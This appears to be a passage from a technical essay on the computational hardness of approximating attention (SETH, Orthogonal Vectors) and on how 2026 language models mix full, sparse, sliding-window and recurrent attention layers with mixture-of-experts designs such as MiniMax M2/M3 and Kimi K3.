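At the threshold, where entries have size $\sqrt{\log n}$, a score can reach $\log n$. The exponential in the softmax turns that into a weight of $n$, so one token can outweigh all the others together. With much smaller entries, no token can stand out so strongly. For keys of this length, attention therefore takes little compute to approximate when it is too diffuse to single out one token, and becomes hard to approximate at about the point where it is sharp enough for exact recall.

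Real models may not be on the easy side. The natural logarithm of a million is about 14, while attention heads often have 64 or 128 dimensions. But results of this kind describe growth as $n$ increases and leave out constant factors, so they can't establish which side a model is on at any particular length.

Alman and Song's result also left a large gap, because it ruled out only extreme accuracy. It still allowed a linear-time algorithm with an error of $n^{-100}$, which nobody could tell from an exact one. *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard* (Haverbeck, Amo Alonso and colleagues, September 2026) closed this gap. If all values lie between 0 and 1, always answering ½ gives an error of at most ½. The paper proves that, under SETH and at the same dimension and entry size, no truly subquadratic algorithm can guarantee a smaller error.

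They extended the result to text generation, where software can prepare the KV cache in advance. Even after lengthy preparation, no algorithm can guarantee a useful approximation for each new token in time that grows truly more slowly than the text. Nor can any algorithm guarantee finding, in that time, a small set of keys that receives a substantial share of the attention, even when such a set exists. So methods that try to save time by reading only the most relevant part of the cache may work well on ordinary text, but they can't be guaranteed to work on all texts.

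Attention is hard to compute quickly because a fast algorithm for it would also quickly find the best match for every query, a problem that computer scientists have studied for decades. *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (Huang and Chen, 2026) shows this connection by using one set of vectors as both the keys and the values and multiplying the queries by roughly $8\log_2 n$. The softmax then concentrates so heavily on the best match that the average score under its weights is within ⅛ of the highest score. If all scores are whole numbers, rounding this average gives the highest score exactly.

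Huang and Chen did find a subquadratic algorithm for any fixed dimension $d$. Its running time, apart from smaller factors, is

$$n^{\,2-2/(\lfloor d/2\rfloor+1)}$$

In two or three dimensions this is almost linear, and in four it is $n^{4/3}$, but at 128 dimensions the exponent is about 1.97. For a million tokens, that would save only about a third of the work even without overhead, and the algorithm's overhead grows with the dimension.

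### The hypothesis behind the hardness results

SETH concerns $k$-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to $n$ variables satisfies a list of clauses with at most $k$ variables each. Trying every assignment takes about $2^n$ steps. According to SETH, for every $\varepsilon>0$ there is some $k$ for which $k$-SAT can't be solved in time $2^{(1-\varepsilon)n}$, so no method does much better than trying every assignment when $k$ is large.

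In October 2026, AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it. Their algorithms solve $k$-SAT, for any fixed $k$, in time

$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

apart from factors that grow much more slowly. The exponent grows more slowly than $n$, so the algorithms also refute the weaker Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains. According to Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of its algorithm without human input. Both companies produced proofs that a computer can check.

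Haverbeck and colleagues had published their result only a month earlier, and its stated assumption was now false. That doesn't make attention easy to compute, because the argument relies on an intermediate problem called Orthogonal Vectors. Given two sets of $n$ vectors of zeros and ones, the task is to decide whether you can pick one vector from each set so that the two have no 1 in the same place.

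To reduce SAT to Orthogonal Vectors, we split the variables into two halves and list all $2^{n/2}$ assignments of each half. We turn each assignment into a vector with one entry per clause, which is 0 if the assignment satisfies the clause and 1 if it doesn't. Two vectors, one from each half, are orthogonal exactly when their assignments together satisfy every clause. A truly subquadratic algorithm for Orthogonal Vectors would therefore refute SETH, but a fast algorithm for SAT doesn't provide one for Orthogonal Vectors.

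Huang and Chen note that Alman and Song's argument relies directly on the Orthogonal Vectors Hypothesis, the conjecture that this problem has no truly subquadratic algorithm for vectors of length on the order of $\log n$. Haverbeck and colleagues built on the same argument, so their stronger result should survive too.

Chukhin (2026) reports in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* that the hypothesis was still open in November 2026. The best known algorithm's advantage over checking all pairs shrinks towards zero as the vectors get longer. Chukhin also proved, without unproven assumptions, that circuits with a fixed number of layers of AND and OR gates need nearly $n^2$ gates for somewhat longer vectors.

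There is less reason to trust the hypothesis now than in September, though. SETH was its main support. A conjecture about finding tightly connected groups in hypergraphs had also supported the hardness of Orthogonal Vectors for longer vectors, but Fischer (2026) refuted it with the help of AI in *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False*. Fischer observes that every refutation of one of these hypotheses has used algebraic algorithms, and Chukhin's circuits model such algorithms poorly.

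A weaker replacement for SETH doesn't help either. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) showed that many results based on ETH survive, with slightly smaller exponents, under a conjecture from 1990. That conjecture rules out only much faster SAT algorithms, so it gives no quadratic lower bound for Orthogonal Vectors through the reduction above.

### Whether language needs exact attention

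Even if true, the Orthogonal Vectors Hypothesis would not rule out a subquadratic model that matches a Transformer at language. The hardness results concern algorithms that approximate attention on every possible input. Mamba and Gated DeltaNet instead compute different functions, which should be judged by whether they predict text as well as attention does.

The hypothesis does imply that any model that processes its prompt in truly subquadratic time, whatever its architecture, must fail on some prompts that list two large sets of vectors and ask whether any pair is orthogonal. People rarely ask such questions, but they do ask models to find contradictions between two long contracts, which can also involve comparing many pairs of passages. Nobody has shown that real contracts resemble the worst case.

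Ordinary text has structure that an algorithm can exploit. Haverbeck and colleagues acknowledge that fast approximations often work well in practice and that Transformers tolerate fairly crude ones. They conclude that such methods must rely on properties of the data. The evidence against relying on a purely fixed-size memory for recall comes from the counting argument and from experiments, neither of which depends on an unproven hypothesis about computation time.

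## Why the Transformer has lasted, and what the models of 2026 use

While researchers were developing these rivals, engineers made the Transformer much more efficient. Each efficiency gain reduced the advantage a new architecture could offer, and one of the largest required no change to attention.

### Mixture-of-experts

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model splits the feed-forward sublayer into many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token.

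Each of its MoE layers has 256 experts and a router that chooses among them. The router multiplies the token's vector with a learned vector for each expert, which gives 256 scores. It keeps the eight highest and scales them to sum to one. The eight chosen experts process the token, and the layer averages their outputs under those weights. It then adds the output of a shared expert that processes every token, so that the others don't all have to learn the same common patterns:

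$$y = E_{\text{shared}}(x) + \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{top }8} g_i\,E_i(x)$$

Here $x$ is the token's vector, $E_i(x)$ the output of expert $i$ and $g_i$ its weight.

Without some correction, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts. An expert that gets more tokens early on learns faster, so the router sends it still more. Uneven use also slows the layer, because the experts sit on different chips and the layer has to wait for the busiest one. Developers used to add a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, but the penalty competes with the goal of predicting text. DeepSeek V3 relies mainly on a small bias added to each expert's score when the router picks the top eight. The training software lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones. The bias doesn't enter the weights $g_i$.

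Many small experts work better than a few large ones. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a report from the Chinese developer MiniMax, compares two models that each have 17.8 billion parameters and use 2 billion of them per token. One has 32 experts and uses two at a time, while the other has 128 smaller experts and uses eight. After 500 billion tokens of training, the model with 128 experts scored 24.1 on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 19.6 for the other. It also scored higher on programming, 32.5 to 29.7, and the two were almost equal on general knowledge.

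MoE reduces the computation in the feed-forward sublayer, the second item on Huyen's list. This computation still grows with the square of the width, but V3 uses only about one eighteenth of its parameters per token, which cuts it by a large constant factor. The hardware still has to hold all 671 billion parameters. MoE also works with any replacement for attention, so it gives the Transformer no advantage over a recurrent model. It mainly weakened the case for replacing the feed-forward sublayer, which Monarch Mixer had tried to do.

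### Cheaper attention

FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and others published in 2022, computes exactly the same attention with far less memory traffic. A simple implementation writes every score to the GPU's main memory. For a million tokens, that is $10^{12}$ scores per head, or 2 TB at 2 bytes each. FlashAttention loads the keys and values in blocks and keeps only three running quantities for each query: the highest score so far $m$, the sum of the exponentials $\ell$ and the weighted sum of the values $o$. A new score $s$ with value $v$ changes them to

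$$m' = \max(m, s), \qquad \ell' = e^{m-m'}\ell + e^{s-m'}, \qquad o' = e^{m-m'}o + e^{s-m'}v$$

and the output at the end is $o/\ell$. The temporary memory now grows in proportion to the text instead of its square. The number of comparisons is unchanged, so the arithmetic is still quadratic.

Two other techniques shrink the KV cache. With grouped-query attention, several query heads share one set of keys and values. MiniMax's M2 has 48 query heads and 8 key-value heads, which cuts its cache to a sixth, or about 50 GB instead of almost 300 GB at its maximum length of 192,000 tokens. Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced, stores one compressed vector per token and layer, from which the heads derive their keys and values. In DeepSeek V3, this vector and a small position key take up 576 numbers, compared with more than 32,000 for separate keys and values for its 128 heads. Both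 techniques shrink the cache by a constant factor. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the resources needed still grow with the number of stored entries.

Sparse attention keeps the whole cache but reads only a selected part of it for each new token. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes a version with two branches. A lightweight index branch scores all earlier blocks of tokens and selects a fixed number, always including the nearest. The main branch then computes exact attention over the selected blocks. In a model with 109 billion parameters, this design matched the quality of grouped-query attention and reduced the attention arithmetic per token by a factor of 28.4 at a million tokens. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, reports smaller measured gains of 14.2 times for processing the prompt and 7.6 times for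 generating text.

With sparse attention, each token in the main branch reads the same amount however long the text is, so what was the largest computation no longer grows quadratically. The index branch's computation still does, because it scans everything that came before each token, although each comparison takes much less arithmetic. This scan fits the finding of Haverbeck and colleagues that no method can guarantee finding the important keys without nearly a full scan.

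Sliding-window attention goes further by reading only the most recent tokens, often a few thousand or fewer. Computation then grows linearly with sequence length and the cache has a maximum size, but the layer cannot access older tokens. Most developers who use it therefore keep full attention in some other layers.

### MiniMax's return to full attention

More efficient attention explains why developers had less need for a rival to the Transformer, but not why a company that had already adopted one would give it up, as MiniMax did in 2025. Its M1 model, released in June, was a hybrid in which most layers used Lightning Attention, a form of linear attention. M1's successor, M2, released that October, used full attention in all 62 layers.

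Haohai Sun, who led M2's pre-training, gave the company's reasons in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* and put the difficulty of testing first. MiniMax's hybrid had looked as good as full attention on the standard benchmarks of the time, but at a larger scale it was clearly worse at complex multi-step reasoning. The team built new tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it passed them, but could not tell whether those tests would still predict performance in a larger model, or which other weaknesses they had missed. Harder tasks also need far more computation before a difference becomes statistically significant. Some problems appeared only late, such as the numerical precision errors the team ran into during M1's reinforcement learning.

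The software for linear attention was also less mature. Sun wrote that, in theory, linear attention becomes more efficient than full attention at a few thousand tokens. In practice, many linear designs spend most of their time moving data, even in training, and leave much of the GPU's arithmetic capacity unused. Sun named three unsolved problems in serving such models: they were more sensitive to low-precision storage, and they did not yet work well with prefix caching or with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them all at once. Sun thought all three seemed solvable.

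The figures MiniMax published with M2, however, concern sliding windows, not linear attention. The company switched part of M2's attention to sliding windows and continued training for hundreds of billions of tokens or more. On two retrieval tests with 32,000 tokens, the windowed and full-attention versions both scored 99. With 128,000 tokens, the windowed version scored 72 and 93, compared with 90 and 99 for the full version. After fine-tuning, the two tied on a mathematics competition. On a customer-service test for telecom agents, the windowed version scored 21.0 and the full version 32.5, but on the retail version of the test, the windowed version led 67.5 to 62.3.

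These results support Sun's point about testing, since an evaluation that stopped at 32,000 tokens would have missed the damage. They are weaker evidence against hybrids in general. Sun thinks the model formed its long-range retrieval heads early in training and could hardly rebuild them after the switch, a problem that a model trained as a hybrid from the start doesn't face. tscholak, whose team was building hybrids, also objected in *Trouble in LA LA Land* (2025) that MiniMax had never declared efficient attention dead, though many readers thought it had.

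MiniMax gave up full attention in most layers within eight months. Its M3, released in June 2026, uses sparse attention in 57 of its 60 layers and full attention in the other three, but the design still keeps every token available.

### Why prefix caching matters

Prefix caching has a large effect on price. In a conversation or a long programming session, each request begins with the same text as the one before. With full attention, the server can keep the keys and values of that text and process only what is new. It can also reuse any shorter prefix of that text by cutting the cache at the right token.

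A recurrent state can't be cut in this way, because it blends all the tokens together. The server has to save a copy of the state at every point it may need to return to. In the earlier example of a 60-layer model, one copy took up as much memory as the KV cache of 512 tokens. Storing a copy every 512 tokens would therefore eliminate the memory savings.

The prices for Kimi K3, a hybrid from the Chinese company Moonshot, give an idea of what is at stake. Kimi (2026), the name under which Moonshot publishes, charges \$3.00 per million input tokens, or \$0.30 if they are already in the cache, and reports that more than 90% are in programming work. At exactly 90%, the average price is

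$$0.9 \times 0.30 + 0.1 \times 3.00 = 0.57 \text{ dollars}$$

Without prefix caching, the same input would cost about five times as much, enough to cancel much of what a recurrent design saves elsewhere. Kimi wrote its own prefix caching for the recurrent layers and contributed it to vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, nine months after Sun had listed the problem as unsolved.

Software lock-in is therefore real but probably temporary, and AI is weakening it. According to Kimi, late in K3's development an early version of the model did most of the team's work on GPU kernels, the low-level programs that run each operation. Chips are also less of an obstacle now, since newer designs such as Mamba-2 suit GPUs much better. The cost of testing seems likely to last longer, because a company still can't know how a new design behaves at full scale until it has paid for a full-scale model.

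### What leading open models use

Tan and colleagues at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, examined the attention in 58 model releases. None of the six from 2022 and 2023 mixed different kinds of attention. Nine of the 25 from 2024 and 2025 did, as did 17 of the 27 from 2026 up to September. They count any mixture, including sliding windows with full attention, so their total is larger than the number of hybrids with recurrent layers.

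They also listed the designs of eleven high-scoring open models as of 22 September 2026. The table below draws mostly on that list, plus several other releases as described by their developers, and is sorted by how much full attention remains.

| Model | Release | Parameters (active) | Layers with full attention | Other layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | Feb 2026 | 230B (10B) | all 62 | none |
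| K2-Horizon | Sep 2026 | 375B (23B) | all | none |
| Kimi K3 | Jul 2026 | 2.8T (104B) | 24 of 93 | 69 Kimi Delta Attention |
| Qwen3.5 | Feb 2026 | 397B (17B) | 1 in 4 | Gated DeltaNet |
| Qwen3.8 | Aug 2026 | 2.4T (95B) | 1 in 4 | Gated DeltaNet |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Dec 2025 | 30B (3.5B) | 6 of 29 | 23 Mamba-2 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Sep 2026 | 1.02T (42B) | 10 of 70 | 60 sliding-window |
| Ling 2.5 | Feb 2026 | 1T (63B) | 1 in 8 | Lightning Attention |
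| MiniMax M3 | Jun 2026 | 428B (23B) | 3 of 60 | 57 sparse |
| GLM-5.3 | Aug 2026 | 744B (40B) | none | all sparse |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Aug 2026 | 1.6T (49B) | none | compressed, partly sparse |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Aug 2026 | 176B (6B) | none | 3 Gated DeltaNet to 1 sparse |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Aug 2026 | 320B (18B) | none | 34 Kimi Delta Attention, 11 sparse |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Nov 2026 | 2.8T | none | 69 Kimi Delta Attention, 24 sparse |

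Of the eleven models on the September list, only K2-Horizon used full attention throughout. Five had recurrent layers, and five had no full attention. But all eleven kept some way of looking up individual earlier tokens, so none relied on a fixed-size memory alone.

High scores don't show that one kind of attention is better, because the models also differ in size, data and training. K2-Horizon, which is unrelated to Kimi K2, goes against the trend by using full attention in every layer. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that the model was the best or second-best open model on most tests of programming and agent work, although it used fewer parameters per token than all but one of the models compared. It did less well in advanced science. A Transformer with full attention in every layer could therefore still compete in the autumn of 2026, at least on quality.

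### Kimi K3

Kimi K3 is the largest model in the table and the most demanding test so far of a recurrent layer. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, calls it essentially a scaled-up production version of Kimi Linear, the 48-billion-parameter hybrid that outperformed its full-attention counterpart. Kimi K3 keeps the ratio of about three Kimi Delta Attention layers to each layer of multi-head latent attention, so only 24 of its 93 layers need a KV cache that grows with the text. The text can be up to about a million tokens long.

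Kimi K3's MoE layers are much sparser than DeepSeek V3's. The router chooses 16 of 896 experts, and the model card, Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*, also lists two shared experts. Before the chosen experts process a token, the layer compresses the token's vector from 7,168 numbers to 3,584, which makes each expert smaller. K3 balances the load across experts by deriving the allocation directly from the distribution of the router's scores, so nobody has to tune how fast a bias changes.

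K3 also changes how information passes between layers. In an ordinary Transformer, each layer adds its output to a running sum, which the next layer takes as its input. K3's "attention residuals" let a layer give different weights to the outputs of earlier layers. Raschka reports that this improved results slightly but consistently, and added about 4% to the cost of training and 2% to the cost of inference. K3 also has no separate signal for word order, because its recurrent layers already process the tokens in sequence.

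At its release, K3 trailed the best closed models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, overall but beat the other models in Kimi's comparison. A fixed-size memory should hurt most on AA-LCR, which tests reasoning over long documents, yet K3 scored 74.7%, compared with 73.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 70.0% for Fable 5. The lead is small, but these results show no sign of the deficit that MiniMax had found in its own hybrid.

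Kimi reports that K3 improved "overall scaling efficiency" by a factor of about 2.5 over its predecessor, K2. Roughly, K2's recipe would need 2.5 times as much compute to reach the same quality. K2 was a strong baseline because it already combined a very sparse MoE with multi-head latent attention. But the figure reflects the combined effect of the recurrent layers, the attention residuals, the sparser MoE, and better data and training methods. Without a comparison to a full-attention version of K3 trained in the same way, it can't show how much the recurrent layers contributed. The much smaller Kimi Linear experiment is still the better evidence on that question.

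In November, Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro, which replaces the remaining 24 full-attention layers with sparse ones, where each token attends to at most 2,048 earlier positions, or about 0.2% of a million-token text. Moonshot describes the model as K3 with much more post-training. It scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. The extra training may have hidden some loss of quality from the sparse layers. Even so, a model with no full-attention layers now comes close to the best closed models on at least one demanding test.

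Whether it still counts as a Transformer depends on the definition. NVIDIA (2026) lists K3's architecture type as "Transformer", although three quarters of the model's layers are recurrent.

### What the closed labs disclose

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic disclose much less about their main models. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI called it a Transformer-style model but withheld its size and all other architectural details. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 described the models as sparse MoE Transformers but gave no parameter counts. Anthropic's interpretability papers analyse Claude models as Transformers, also without giving their sizes. All these descriptions are older than the current models, and people use "Transformer" so loosely that the descriptions would fit most of the designs in the table.

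The labs' open models are indirect evidence of how their best models are designed. OpenAI's gpt-oss, released in August 2025, alternates sliding-window layers with full-attention layers, and Google's Gemma 3 has five sliding-window layers for each full-attention layer. Sun, whose team had failed to make such a mixture work, was "pretty surprised" by the structure of gpt-oss. Neither model has recurrent layers, but a company's best models may be designed differently from its open ones.

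OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer to lead its research on AI architecture, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Hires Google AI Veteran Noam Shazeer After $2.7B Character.AI Deal*. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI hires Google DeepMind researcher Noam Shazeer away from Google* (2026), citing The Information, described the work as both designing new architectures and developing the Transformer further. Shazeer, a co-author of *Attention Is All You Need* and a technical co-lead of Gemini, announced his move from Google in June 2026, as Neowin's *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer is leaving for OpenAI* (2026) reported. He had also led the 2017 work that brought MoE to large language models, and in 2019 he proposed sharing keys and values between heads, the idea behind grouped-query attention.
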